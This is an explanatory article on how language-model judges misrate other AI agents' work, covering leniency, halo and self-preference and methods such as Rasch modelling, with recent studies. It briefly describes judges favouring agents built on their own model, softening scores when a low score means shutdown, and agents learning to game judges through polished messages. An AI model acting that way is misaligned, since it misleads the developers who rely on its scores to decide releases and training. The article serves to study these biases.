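# Rating biases when language models appraise the performance of other agents

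## How people and language models rate performance

A performance rating is a judgement of how well someone did a piece of work, usually given as a number on a short scale. Managers have rated employees this way for more than a century, and psychologists have documented errors in the ratings for most of that time. AI developers now ask language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to rate the work of other AI systems.

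Suppose a company asks a coding agent to fix a billing program that puts the wrong due date on some invoices. The agent is a language model that can open files, run programs and edit code by itself until it reports the job finished. It reads the code, rewrites one function, runs the full set of tests fourteen times when two would have been enough, and ends with a clear, well-organised message about the repair. The new code gives the right date for nearly every invoice but still fails on those issued on 29 February. A second language model then reads the record of the run and scores it from 1 to 5 for correctness, efficiency and communication. Experienced engineers who read the same record settle on 3, 2 and 5.

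The agent that did the repair is the worker agent. The model that scores it is the judge.

### What a judge receives and what its scores do

A judge reads the task that the company set, a rubric (the written criteria and the scale) and the trajectory. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, defines a trajectory as the complete record of one attempt at a task, including the agent's outputs, reasoning, tool calls and intermediate results. Developers sometimes add a reference solution or the results of automatic tests. Tests are often better than a judge for checking correctness, but they catch the 29 February fault only if somebody wrote one for that date, and ordinary software tests don't measure whether a message is clear.

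The judge generates its answer piece by piece, basing each piece on this input and on what it has already written. The answer typically contains a short explanation and a score. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes two ways developers can ask for the scores. The judge may score each criterion in a separate request, or it may read the whole rubric and score every criterion in one answer. In the second arrangement, the 5 for communication may already be in the text when the judge scores efficiency. Rao and Callison-Burch use separate requests as their main method, for a reason taken from the psychology of human rating: people who score several qualities together tend to let one score influence the next.

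Teams use the resulting scores to decide whether to release an agent. Anthropic argues that good evaluations let a team find problems before users do, while a team without them discovers faults in production and creates new ones when fixing the old. Teams also use the scores to choose between agents, or between the models the agents run on. *Evals for subjective, stateful agents* (Zhu and Arasanipalai, 2026) describes a rubric-driven system that the media software company Descript uses each time it considers a change of model. The system replays real user projects and reports on quality, cost, speed and errors in under six hours.

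Scores also serve as training rewards. The developer has the worker agent attempt many tasks, a judge scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. Errors in the judge's scores can therefore change how the agent behaves. If a tidy final message raises the correctness score, training will produce tidier messages, whether or not the code improves.

How much a rating error matters depends on how the rating is used. A judge that adds a point to every score would push the faulty billing repair past a release threshold of 4 for correctness. It could still rank two agents correctly, at least until the better one reaches the top of the scale. A judge that favours one of the agents can rank them in the wrong order, and changing the threshold won't fix that.

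### Performance appraisal and Thorndike's officers

The human counterpart to a language model rating other agents is the performance appraisal, an organisation's formal and usually periodic evaluation of an employee's work, most often by the immediate manager. Appraisals remain the norm, despite press reports that they are disappearing. Murphy and DeNisi, in *New approaches to dealing with performance management* (2023), cite a survey of 472 organisations in 22 countries, nearly all of which had a formal system.

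Murphy and DeNisi sort the uses of appraisal into four groups. Organisations compare people to decide on pay, promotion and layoffs; identify one person's strengths and weaknesses to plan training; check other personnel systems, for instance by seeing whether a hiring test picks out people who later do well; and keep records. Judges' scores have much the same uses. Choosing between two coding agents means comparing workers, while a training reward acts on one worker's strengths and weaknesses. Murphy and DeNisi also warn that these purposes conflict, because a system that measures overall performance well is often poor at showing particular weaknesses. The average of the billing agent's three scores, 3.3, would be enough to rank it against other agents but would hide its inefficiency.

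In 1920 the American psychologist Edward Thorndike examined the scores that officers had given to men under them, and found that the scores for different qualities rose and fell together far too closely. An early handbook for personnel staff, *Procedures in employment psychology*, reproduces some of the figures as correlations, where 0 means that two ratings have no linear relation and 1 means they have a perfect positive one. In one judge's ratings of 137 aviation cadets, intelligence correlated 0.58 with leadership, 0.64 with character and 0.51 with physique. Across eight judges, general ability as an officer correlated on average 0.67 with flying ability, a highly specialised skill.

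Ratings of intelligence correlated almost as closely with physique as with leadership, though a real link with leadership is easier to believe. The correlations were also suspiciously similar in size. Thorndike concluded that the raters thought of each man as generally good or generally inferior and let that impression influence the separate scores. Correlations alone cannot show how much of the pattern was error, because some cadets really were better than others at several things.

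*Rating the Ratings* (Saal, Downey and Lahey, 1980) traces how researchers soon added other errors to this one. In 1922, Kingsbury described raters who habitually score high or low and raters who fear making distinctions. Kneeland seems to have coined the term "lenient" in 1929 for raters who score well above the middle of the scale, and Ford added "severe" in 1931. By 1954, when Guilford treated the subject systematically, researchers had also described raters who compare others with themselves and raters who score two traits more similarly when the traits are next to each other on the form.

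### Five errors, one billing repair

The table applies the main entries in that catalogue to the billing repair. The engineers agreed on scores of 3 for correctness, 2 for efficiency and 5 for communication, and the table lists scores in that order.

| Error | Meaning | What the judge gives |
|---|---|---|
| Leniency | Scoring higher than the work deserves, across the board | 4, 3, 5 |
| Severity | Scoring lower than the work deserves, across the board | 2, 1, 4 |
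| Central tendency | Crowding scores around the middle of the scale and avoiding its ends | 3, 3, 3 |
| Halo error | Letting an overall impression or one trait shift the scores on other traits, beyond any real link between them | 5, 4, 5, because the closing message reads so well |
| Similarity bias | Scoring a worker higher because it resembles the rater | 4, 3, 5 for an agent that runs on the judge's own model; 3, 2, 5 for an equally good repair by a different model |

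Self-preference is similarity bias at its extreme: the judge favours its own outputs.

The lenient row and the first half of the similarity row contain identical numbers, and those in the halo row are close. A single scored run is therefore not enough to distinguish these errors. Detecting leniency requires scores from many runs, both good and bad, while detecting similarity bias requires comparing scores for workers who resemble the judge with scores for workers who do not. The indices researchers use to distinguish these errors also have problems.

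Several of the studies that Saal and colleagues reviewed called a rater lenient when the average score was above the midpoint of the scale. This assumes that the average worker deserves a middling score, but employers try to hire and train people who perform better than that. A coding agent that repairs nine faults in ten flawlessly deserves mostly 5s for correctness, so a judge that gives those scores is accurate even though their average is above the midpoint. Defining leniency as scoring work higher than it deserves avoids this mistake, but requires knowing the deserved score.

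Saal and colleagues also distinguish central tendency from restriction of range, which is the clustering of ratings at any point on the scale. A judge that gives nearly everything a 4 has restricted its range without showing central tendency in the strict sense, but its ratings are just as useless for telling workers apart.

Halo likewise has two parts, true halo and halo error. True halo is the real correlation between traits, which exists because good workers are often good at several things. An agent that understands the billing code, for example, will probably both fix it and explain it. Halo error is any correlation the rater adds. In 1977 the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson also distinguished a strong form of the effect from a weaker one. In the strong form, which only an experiment can establish, the overall impression alters a trait's score even though the rater has all the evidence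 needed to judge that trait separately. In the weaker form, the impression only fills in for evidence that is missing or ambiguous. A judge shows the strong form if the trajectory contains a failed test for 29 February and the judge still gives 5 for correctness because the message was good. If the record has no such test, the judge may be guessing from the message.

Similarity bias has the least research history of the five. Saal and colleagues mention a "similar-to-me" error only briefly, because it had played a minor part in the research up to then. The idea had appeared much earlier, though, as one of several explanations for why supervisors rate long-serving staff above newcomers.

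### Why people misrate, and what could carry over

Managers in firms tend to err toward high ratings. *When Algorithms Rate Performance* (Rilke and Sliwka, 2026) collects published distributions of ratings on five-point scales. In these, managers rarely use the bottom two grades, and they put the largest group of employees in the middle grade or the one above it. Explanations fall roughly into two groups, those in which raters are unable to rate more accurately and those in which they don't want to.

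Memory belongs to the first family. A supervisor has to judge a year of somebody else's work without having seen most of it. Brown's textbook chapter *Performance Appraisal Part 2* divides the task into observing, encoding, storing, retrieving and integrating, and information can be lost or distorted at every step. Research reviewed in the National Research Council's *Pay for Performance* (1991) suggests that supervisors turn what they see into judgements about general traits, such as maturity or competence, and store those. When a form later asks about particular behaviour, they may reconstruct the behaviour from the trait, which would produce halo error without any ill will.

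A judge has the trajectory in front of it and doesn't have to remember a year of work, so memory problems carry over only in a changed form. Some runs are too long for a model to take in at once, so developers cut or summarise them, and a model may make poor use of details buried in a long input. Ignorance of the job transfers more directly. Brown writes that halo is most likely when raters know little about the work or the person. A judge that cannot work out whether the date function handles leap years must still give a score for correctness, and it may base that score on the agent's confident closing message.

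*Procedures in employment psychology* reports that judges rate their friends higher than others, and it gives three reasons why a supervisor favours older employees. He will not admit that time under his direction has brought no improvement, he has stopped noticing familiar weaknesses, and he identifies with employees who are "perhaps more like him". A language model judge may be the same model as an agent it rates, or share its style of reasoning and explanation. The judge could then favour that agent without any affection, because familiar text fits more easily with what the judge would itself have produced.

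A language model judge could be as tactful and encouraging as a manager who wants to avoid conflict, even without the manager's reasons. Brown notes that supervisors who dread an employee's reaction rate more leniently, and that agreeable people rate more leniently than conscientious ones. Research by Wang, Wong and Kwong, which HKUST (2010) summarises, found that raters inflate some people's grades and deflate others' to suit their goals, and that the direction depends on how well the person being rated performs. A model judge doesn't have to work with the coding agent afterwards, but it may have picked up a conflict-averse manner in training. After learning from human writing, most models go through a further stage in which developers reward the kinds of answer that people approve of, and people often approve of tact and encouragement.

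Supervisors also have incentives to inflate ratings, as Alan Colquitt, Kevin Murphy and Rob Ollander-Krane argued in a 2015 debate on abolishing ratings, which Pulakos introduces in *Background to the Debate*. They said that high ratings bring subordinates more money, keep relations pleasant and make the supervisor look competent, while few organisations reward accuracy or punish inflation. They cited a survey in which 89% of companies tied pay to ratings. They were arguing an assigned side, and Murphy has since defended appraisal in print, but the incentives they describe are real. A language model judge has no salary or team to manage, but its instructions may mention that a low score will get the worker agent shut down or retrained, and the human writing it learned from has many examples of people softening their judgments under such conditions. If a developer rewards the judge during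 training for particular verdicts, it has something closer to an incentive of its own.

Rilke and Sliwka suggest a more general way that models could become lenient raters. Written appraisals, managers' messages and public discussion of business leaders tend to favour praise and avoid harsh judgments, so a model trained on such text may do the same when it has no objective standard to go by. It would then be lenient without having the motives that make human raters lenient.

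The questions for the evidence are whether judges show the same patterns as human raters and, if so, whether they do so for the same reasons. The reasons matter in practice because a correction has to address the cause. For decades organisations tried to improve appraisals with better scales and rater training. In the debate that Pulakos moderated, the opponents of ratings cited Murphy and Jeanette Cleveland, who had argued in 1995 that these remedies assumed raters lacked the knowledge or tools to rate well, when the trouble lay mostly in what raters wanted. If that is right, a remedy that did little for managers' ratings might work for judges, which have no subordinates to placate. It could also fail for a new reason. A clearer description of what earns a 3 for correctness would help a judge that misread the scale, but would do little for one that missed the 29 February fault.

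## How rating errors are told apart from real differences in performance

Suppose the company gives the billing repair to four coding agents, and two judges score each attempt from 1 to 5 for correctness and communication. Experienced engineers also score the attempts, and their scores count as the true ones. The scores below are invented, and each pair lists correctness first.

| Agent | True scores | Judge A | Judge B |
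|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2 |
| 2 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| 3 | 3, 5 | 3, 5 | 2, 4 |
| 4 | 4, 5 | 4, 5 | 3, 4 |
| Average | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

Judge A makes no errors, but someone who saw only its scores might suspect leniency and halo error. Its average is above the midpoint of the scale because these agents are slightly better than middling, though many older studies would have counted this as leniency. Its scores for correctness and communication correlate at 0.71, which is higher than the 0.67 that Thorndike found between officers' general ability and their flying. Judge A's correlation is entirely true halo, because the agents that repair the code better also tend to explain it better.

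Judge B takes one point off every score. Its scores still correlate perfectly with Judge A's and with the true scores, because subtracting the same amount from every score leaves a correlation unchanged. If the company releases agents that score at least 3 for correctness, it would release three using Judge A's scores but only one using Judge B's. Real judges can differ in the same way. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) found gaps of up to 219 points on a 1,000-point essay scale between judges whose correlations with human scores all lay between .47 and .56.

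Without the engineers' scores, nobody could say whether Judge B is severe or Judge A is lenient.

### Splitting a score into parts

Psychometricians, who study measurement in psychology, approach the problem by writing each score as a sum:

score = overall level + agent's quality − judge's severity − trait's difficulty + interactions + noise

Judge B is one point more severe than Judge A. The agents average 3 on correctness and 4 on communication, so correctness is the harder trait. Noise is variation with no identifiable cause, such as when the same judge rereads a trajectory and gives it a different score.

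An interaction is an effect specific to one combination of factors, such as an agent and a trait. Agent 3 communicates far better than it codes, which is a real interaction between agent and trait. A judge that is strict only about correctness creates an interaction between judge and trait. A judge that raises all of one agent's scores creates an interaction between judge and agent, which could come from halo error or self-preference. Saal and colleagues found that some researchers treated any interaction between rater and worker as halo, although statisticians had already warned that this was too simple.

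Separating judges' severity from agents' quality requires the judges to score the same agents, or at least overlapping sets. If Judge A had scored only agents 3 and 4 and Judge B only agents 1 and 2, the gap between their averages could have come from severity, quality, or both. Overlap doesn't help with an error that all the judges share. If both judges scored every agent a point too low, their scores would fit equally well with four agents that were each a point worse.

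### The many-facet Rasch model

Adding and subtracting points works badly near the ends of a scale. A lenient judge can't give a 6 to work that deserves a 5, so its leniency disappears for the best agents. The many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre set out in 1989 and which takes its name from the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, avoids this by describing how likely each score is. A facet is anything that affects scores systematically, here the agent, the judge and the trait. For one agent, judge and trait, the model is:

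log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − α − δ − τₖ

Pₖ is the probability that the judge gives score k, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability that it gives score k−1. Their ratio is the odds of the higher score against the lower one, and the natural logarithm of those odds has no upper or lower limit. θ is the agent's ability, α the judge's severity and δ the trait's difficulty. The threshold τₖ is the difficulty of moving from score k−1 to score k. Each step has its own threshold because the step from 4 to 5 may be harder than the step from 2 to 3.

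Suppose an agent's ability is 1.5, the judge's severity is 0.5, the trait's difficulty is 0.2 and the threshold for a 4 is 0.8. The right-hand side is then 0, so the judge is as likely to give a 4 as a 3. If the judge's severity is 1.5, with the other values unchanged, the right-hand side is −1 and a 4 is 0.37 times as likely as a 3.

A computer program estimates all these values together from the scores. Each judge's severity, α, then no longer depends on whether the judge happened to draw good agents or easy traits. The Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), an introduction by the language-testing researcher Thomas Eckes, shows how examiners use the estimates to correct candidates' marks for the luck of drawing a strict rater. The raters don't all have to read everything. *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment* (Eckes and Jin, 2022) analysed a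 German writing test in which each of 307 essays went to two of 18 raters, and one rater also marked two essays from every other rater's pile. This overlap connected the raters, although 88% of the possible ratings were missing.

Severity is still measured relative to a zero point, which may be the average judge or a set of trusted human scores. If the zero point is the average judge and that judge is lenient, a judge with a severity of zero is lenient too.

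### Finding halo in what is left over

The basic Rasch formula has no term for halo, so analysts look for it in the residuals, which are the differences between the scores a judge gave each agent on each trait and the scores the formula predicts. If a judge's residuals for correctness and communication are both positive for some agents and both negative for others, something other than estimated ability is moving the two scores together. This residual halo is better evidence of error than the raw correlation of 0.71, because subtracting the predicted scores has already removed the effect of the agents' general ability.

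The formula can still miss an error that the judges share. If the same tidy messages impress every judge, the formula will overestimate the ability of the agents that wrote them. Some of the leftover correlation may also reflect real differences in performance, for instance when agents that test their code thoroughly are both more correct and less efficient than their general ability predicts.

Another common check divides the variation of a judge's scores around the predictions by the variation expected. The result is near 1 when the formula fits. Eckes and Jin explain why this check is hard to interpret for halo. A judge with halo gives scores that are too uniform, which pushes the result below 1 when the traits are about equally difficult, but above 1 when their difficulties differ widely, because uniform scores are then far from the predictions.

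A newer model by Jin and Chiu sorts raters into two classes. A normal rater applies a separate difficulty to each trait, while a halo rater scores every trait as though it had the same difficulty. In simulations, the model put over 99% of raters in the right class. The evidence from real writing tests was weaker. The model flagged three of 12 raters in one study as possible halo cases, but it fitted the data no better than the ordinary formula. The model also works only when the traits differ in difficulty, because otherwise normal and halo raters produce the same scores.

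Two other methods are more direct but need extra ratings. One compares the correlations between a rater's scores on different traits with the same correlations in experts' scores. The other has a different rater score each trait, which is harder to arrange with people than with language models, which can score each trait in a separate request. Even then, the same striking feature of an agent's performance may influence every score.

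Evidence from human raters suggests that true halo and halo error are both large. In *Is there a general factor in ratings of job performance?*, Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Ones (2005) combined 90 years of studies. After they corrected for halo error and three other sources of measurement error, a general factor still accounted for 60% of the variance in performance. Halo error inflated the correlations between traits by 33% in supervisors' ratings and by 63% in colleagues' ratings.

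### Generalizability theory

The Rasch approach estimates a severity for each judge. Generalizability theory instead estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from each source, and how well a result would hold with different judges. It treats the judges in the study as a sample from all those a team might have used.

In the example, the variance between the agents' average scores is 0.83 and the variance between the judges' averages is 0.50. Judge B takes one point off every agent's score, so there is no judge-by-agent interaction, and a single judge can rank the agents with perfect reliability. For deciding whether an agent meets a fixed threshold, the judge's severity counts as error, and differences between agents account for 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.50), or about 0.62, of the relevant variance. Averaging the scores of two such judges would halve the error variance and raise this proportion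 to about 0.77.

Human ratings often contain little information about the worker. *Selection tests work better than we think they do* cites research by Scullen and colleagues in 2000, in which only 21% to 25% of the variance in job ratings came from the person being rated.

Generalizability theory also implies that researchers can estimate a source of error only if their study varies it. If one judge scores every agent under one fixed prompt, researchers cannot estimate the variance between judges from the data.

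### Cronbach's four parts of accuracy

Where true scores exist, researchers can measure the accuracy of ratings directly. Borman (1977), in *Consistency of Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, produced such scores by filming people at work in two jobs and having 14 experts rate the films carefully. The experts agreed closely (median reliability .97), and Borman used their average ratings as the standard for other raters. For coding agents, hidden software tests or engineers' scores can provide the standard.

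A single figure for distance from the true scores can still mislead. Cronbach (1954), in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, the technical report behind a well-known 1955 article, studied how accurately people predict each other's questionnaire answers. Cronbach showed that the average squared difference between predicted and real answers splits exactly into four parts.

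The next table applies this to Judge B and to a new Judge C, which gives every agent 3 for correctness and 4 for communication. Each number in the table measures error, so 0 is perfect, even though two of the names include the word "accuracy".

| Part | What it compares with the true scores | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elevation | The average of all the scores | 1.000 | 0 |
| Differential elevation | How far each agent's average lies above or below the overall average | 0 | 0.625 |
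| Stereotype accuracy | How far each trait's average lies above or below the overall average | 0 | 0 |
| Differential accuracy | Each agent's particular strengths and weaknesses, once the other parts are removed | 0 | 0.125 |
| Total | | 1.000 | 0.750 |

Judge B has a larger total error than Judge C but ranks all four agents correctly, while Judge C's ratings don't distinguish good agents from bad ones.

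Cronbach concluded that people who judge others on little evidence make smaller squared errors by rating everyone nearly alike, even if the evidence is better than chance. A team that chooses the language model judge with the smallest squared error against expert scores may therefore pick one that hardly separates the agents. Cronbach also doubted a study by Chowdhry and Newcomb in which group leaders seemed better than others at predicting their group's opinions. The leaders might have known those opinions well, or they might only have used the right part of the percentage scale.

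Different decisions depend on different parts of rating accuracy. Dickinson (1986), in *Performance Ratings*, a US Air Force paper on appraisal research, links differential elevation to choosing whom to promote, stereotype accuracy to planning training for a group, and differential accuracy to developing one employee. By the same reasoning, elevation matters most when deciding whether an agent meets a release threshold, and differential elevation matters most when choosing between agents. A training reward meant to correct one agent's particular weaknesses depends on differential accuracy.

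### Fewer apparent errors do not mean more accuracy

For decades researchers judged the accuracy of ratings indirectly, from their averages, spreads and trait correlations, because true scores are hard to get. Murphy and Balzer (1989), in *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy*, tested this practice by pooling 10 studies with a combined sample of 1,096. Measures of halo, leniency and range restriction had an average correlation of .05 with Cronbach's four measures of accuracy. After statistical corrections, the 90th percentile of the correlations averaged only .11. Murphy and Balzer found no conditions under which the error measures were better indicators of accuracy, and they recommended against using them for that purpose.

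Correlations between trait ratings are especially poor evidence of rating error. Murphy and Reynolds (1988), in *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, showed people sets of videotapes in which the real correlations between traits varied widely. The correlations in the viewers' ratings varied only a little, and differed reliably only when the real correlations were extremely different. Viewers overestimated the correlations only where the real ones were small. Murphy, Jako and Anhalt (1993), in *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error*, proposed a moratorium on halo indices as outcome measures in applied research.

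This evidence all concerns human raters, but the logical problem is the same for judges. A judge can also be inaccurate without showing every symptom. Judge C, for example, would pass any check on its average. Removing the symptoms doesn't necessarily make ratings more accurate, either. Dickinson describes experiments in which Borman warned raters to avoid leniency and halo. The raters avoided both, but their accuracy did not improve.

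The objection is much weaker for errors that a researcher measures against a known answer. Judge B's missing point is an inaccuracy by definition. An experiment can also hold the work constant, for example by attaching a clumsy message and a polished one to identical code. If the correctness score changes with the message, that change is an error, whatever score the code deserved. A team can use such an experiment to establish one bias and its size, but not to learn how often the judge is right, because other errors may be larger or may cancel it out. Adding up a judge's biases is therefore a poor way to choose between judges.

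### Nine models on a human scale

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) applied the Rasch model to ratings from nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B. The models rated social media comments written by people, so any conclusion about worker agents is an extrapolation. The comments came from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, for which 11,143 people annotated 50,070 comments using ten questions, ranging from whether a comment is disrespectful to whether it calls for genocide.

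Sachdeva and Boudol fixed the comments' hatefulness and the questions' difficulty at the values they had estimated from human ratings, so that they could compare each model's severity with people's. In this analysis, a more severe rater is one who is less likely to call a given comment hateful. All nine models were less severe than the median human. GPT-5.4 was closest, at −0.18, and Llama 3.3 70B was furthest, at −1.27. By the formula, the difference between these two models gives Llama about three times GPT-5.4's odds of choosing the next more hateful answer over the one below it.

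The models erred in opposite directions on different questions, which a single severity score for each model would have hidden. In 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question, the ratings departed significantly from the model's general severity. Every model was more likely to apply the label "hate speech" than its general severity predicted, but the models were generally less likely to agree that a comment dehumanized people or called for violence or genocide. For one comment that told an immigrant to learn the language, 65.2% of human raters agreed that it was dehumanizing, compared with 22.2% of the models. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models interpreted the severe questions more literally.

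The thresholds showed a fault that the agreement figures did not. "Strongly agree" should be harder to reach than "agree", so each threshold (τ) should be higher than the one before. For the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide, the models' thresholds followed no general order, so the five answers did not work as five steps of a scale. The models still agreed well with one another on violence (0.758, where 1 is perfect agreement), but judges can agree because they misuse a scale in the same way.

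Sachdeva and Boudol also reversed the order of the questions. Most models became less likely to flag hatefulness, and the change was significant for the four that ranked lowest on an index of general capability. The reversal affected GPT-OSS 120B most, nearly halving its odds of moving up one answer. Reordering a rubric may therefore change a judge's severity even when the wording of the criteria stays the same.

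### When a reliability figure describes the test cases

Development teams often want a single number for how reliable their LLM judge is. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that this number can depend mostly on the work in the sample. Zhu built 210 short answers to science questions by including or omitting ten specific claims, so the correct verdict on every checklist line was known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged whether each claim was present, and 180 of its responses were usable.

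Zhu first calculated KR-20, a standard reliability coefficient for yes-or-no items, which is high when the checklist lines tend to favour the same answers. It was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the error-free verdicts. KR-20 therefore could not be taken as the judge's reliability, because a judge that made no errors would have scored almost the same.

KR-20 depends heavily on how much the answers differ in quality. In simulations, Zhu kept the judge's error rate at its measured 4.72% and changed only the range of quality, and KR-20 moved from 0.01 to 0.68. When all the answers are about equally good, there is little real difference in quality to make scores on the checklist lines correlate.

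Halo-like errors make the coefficient even more misleading, because a judge that makes several mistakes in the same direction about one answer can look more consistent. KR-20 would have averaged 0.470 if the judge's mistakes had been independent of one another, but they clustered within answers and questions, which raised the average to 0.522.

The dependability index from generalizability theory, in a version that accounts for the pass mark, was confusing for a different reason. It compares squared distances from the pass mark and does not estimate how often a decision is correct. With a pass mark of five claims out of ten, the judge made the right decision 92.8% of the time, but the index was 0.60 for the judge and only 0.54 for the error-free verdicts.

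Zhu recommends reporting, for each checklist line, how often the judge accepts something absent and how often it rejects something present. Haiku 4.5 accepted 10.4% of the missing claims and rejected 0.1% of those present, so its low overall error rate hid a strong tendency toward leniency. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so a team can see which lines to rewrite.

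The exact rates may not carry over to other work, because Zhu tested one small model on artificial answers. Counting every unusable response as wrong would also raise the error rate to 18.3%. But the method requires only cases with known answers. For the billing repair, a team could collect attempts that fail on 29 February and count how many the judge passes on that line.

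## Leniency, severity and crowding at the middle of the scale

In the company ratings that Rilke and Sliwka collected, few employees get a 1 or a 2 and the largest group gets a 3 or a 4. The data include a survey of 63 Fortune 100 companies and one multinational firm's ratings of more than 6,000 managers. Some firms mainly show central tendency, with a tall peak at 3, while others give so many high grades that leniency describes the pattern better.

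In three studies published in February 2026, Rilke and Sliwka tested whether a language model would grade the same way. They had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, rate chief executives, job applications and people doing a typing task. There is no known correct score for a chief executive, but the researchers set the quality of the applications themselves, and the typing task had an exact result. None of the work came from an AI agent doing a job, so applying the findings to worker agents is an extrapolation.

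### Chief executives, job applicants and typists

GPT-5-mini rated the 2024 performance of every S&P 500 chief executive on a scale from "unsatisfactory" (1) to "outstanding" (5). The prompt included each executive's name and company but no results, so the model could draw only on its training. It gave about 60% of the executives a 3 ("meets expectations") and almost none a 1 or a 2.

This resembles a company's appraisals, but it doesn't prove an error, because nobody knows how many of these executives really were unsatisfactory. Rilke and Sliwka therefore tried a second scale on which each grade stood for a fifth of the group, from the best 20% (5) to the worst 20% (1). Each grade should then go to 20% of the executives, even if nobody knows the correct grade for each person. GPT-5-mini put 0.2% of the executives in the bottom fifth and 3.4% in the fifth above it. The new scale reduced the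 crowding at 3, but mostly by moving people up.

Studies have found that people spread their ratings more, and rate more accurately, when they compare several workers at once. Rilke and Sliwka tried this by listing three or five executives in each prompt. The ratings spread out, but the average rose again. Even in groups of five, only 0.8% of executives got a 1 on the scale of fifths.

In the second study, GPT-5-mini wrote short applications for three entry-level jobs. Its instructions gave a randomly chosen quality level for each application, from the bottom 20% of applicants to the top 20%. A separate instance of the model then rated the applications without seeing those instructions. When it rated them one at a time on the scale with grade labels, it mostly gave the worst applications a 2 or a 3 and the next worst a 3 or a 4, but it rated the good ones more accurately.

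The next table gives the average rating under four arrangements. On the scale of fifths, an accurate judge would average 3. The figures for applications are approximate because they come from the study's fitted effects for an application of average quality.

| | Singly, grade labels | In fives, grade labels | Singly, fifths | In fives, fifths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
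| Job applications | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 3.2 |

Rating in groups made the model more lenient towards executives and less lenient towards applicants. Rilke and Sliwka suggest that comparison corrects whichever bias is stronger. The executives' ratings had crowded at 3, so comparison spread them out, mostly upwards, while the applicants' ratings were already too high and could come down. The difference may instead come from the evidence in the prompts, because the model could compare five applications to find the worst, but five executives' names gave it no more to go on than one. Two studies are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

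When the model rated applications in groups of five on the scale of fifths, it put about 20% of them in each grade, as instructed. But matching that distribution did little for accuracy. On the scale with grade labels, rating applications in groups of five instead of singly cut the average distance between rating and intended quality from 0.75 of a grade to 0.51. On the scale of fifths, the distance for groups of five was 0.53. Intended quality is also an imperfect standard, since a model told to write a bottom-fifth application may have written one that deserved a 2.

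The third study reused an experiment in which online workers typed out text from hard-to-read images. Each worker did ten pages of ten images. The rater saw the worker's result on one randomly chosen page, along with the average (42.5% correct) and the spread for all workers. When GPT-5-mini used the grade labels, it still gave 56.5% of the workers a 3. When it used fifths, both the leniency and the crowding disappeared, even though it rated one worker at a time. Unlike in the executive study, the prompt included evidence about each worker and a description of the group to compare it with.

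Rilke and Sliwka then had the model estimate each worker's percentage across all ten pages, as human raters had done in the original experiment. One page is weak evidence, so the best estimate lies between that page's result and the group average. For a worker with 3 images right out of 10, the fitted ratings were about 35 from people and 36 from the model. Another group of people, who knew their rating would set the worker's bonus at two cents a point, gave ratings 9.7 points higher, or about 45 for the same worker. The model's rating stayed at 36 when its prompt mentioned the bonus.

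People were also much less consistent than GPT-5-mini. Together, the page result and whether a bonus was at stake explained 27% of the variation in people's ratings and 99% in the model's. The model's average error was about 9 points smaller than people's without a bonus and nearly 13 points smaller with one. But the model had little room to be generous, because the prompt supplied almost everything it needed to calculate an answer. A judge has more discretion when deciding whether a billing repair that fails on 29 February deserves a 2 or a 3, and this experiment can't show whether a bonus would affect that decision.

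### Twelve judges and 2,377 essays

Sunkavalli's essay audit, published in August 2026, found severity where Rilke and Sliwka had found leniency. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and statistical tests before collecting any data. The audit used 12 models: six Claude models (Sonnet 4, 4.5 and 4.6, Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and Haiku 4.5), three Amazon Nova models, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B. Each model scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam three times. All except Sonnet 4 also scored 1,400 English essays; Amazon's platform withdrew access to Sonnet 4 partway through.

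On the Portuguese essays, which are scored out of 1,000, Llama 3.3 70B was the only lenient judge, averaging 30 points above the human scores. The other 11 judges averaged between 23 and 189 points below them, with Sonnet 4.6 the most severe. The judges' correlations with human scores were all between .47 and .56 and did not reflect this 219-point spread.

The human scores came from essay-correction websites that published no details about their markers, so they are a questionable baseline for judging leniency or severity, though the spread between judges doesn't depend on that baseline. The English essays have a more reliable baseline because two trained raters marked each one. All 11 judges scored below those raters on all four sets of essays, by an average of 12% to 31% of the scale. The two raters differed from each other by at most 1%.

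Gaps of this size can reverse a large share of pass-or-fail decisions. On one set of English essays, Sunkavalli put the pass mark at 4 out of 6 and treated one trained rater's scores as correct. The other trained rater wrongly failed 4% of the essays, while the median judge wrongly failed 66%.

Sunkavalli also divided the variance in the Portuguese scores by source:

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
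|---|---|
| Differences between essays on the same question | 56.7% |
| Differences between essay questions | 3.5% |
| Judges' overall severity | 16.7% |
| A judge's severity on particular questions | 1.0% |
| A judge's view of particular essays | 14.3% |
| The same judge scoring the same essay again | 7.8% |

Severity is the largest source of error in the table and the simplest, since each judge's average offset is a single number. The 14.3% is harder to correct because it comes from disagreements about individual essays, which no fixed adjustment for a judge would remove. The shares also depend on the sample. Sunkavalli selected essays from across the range of human scores, and thinks a sample not selected this way would probably show a larger share for essays and a smaller one for judges.

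The judges also seemed to compress the scale. On average they scored the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays 62 points above the human marks and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Some of this would happen even with a perfect judge, because the essays with the lowest human marks include some that the marker underrated, and those with the highest marks include some that the marker overrated.

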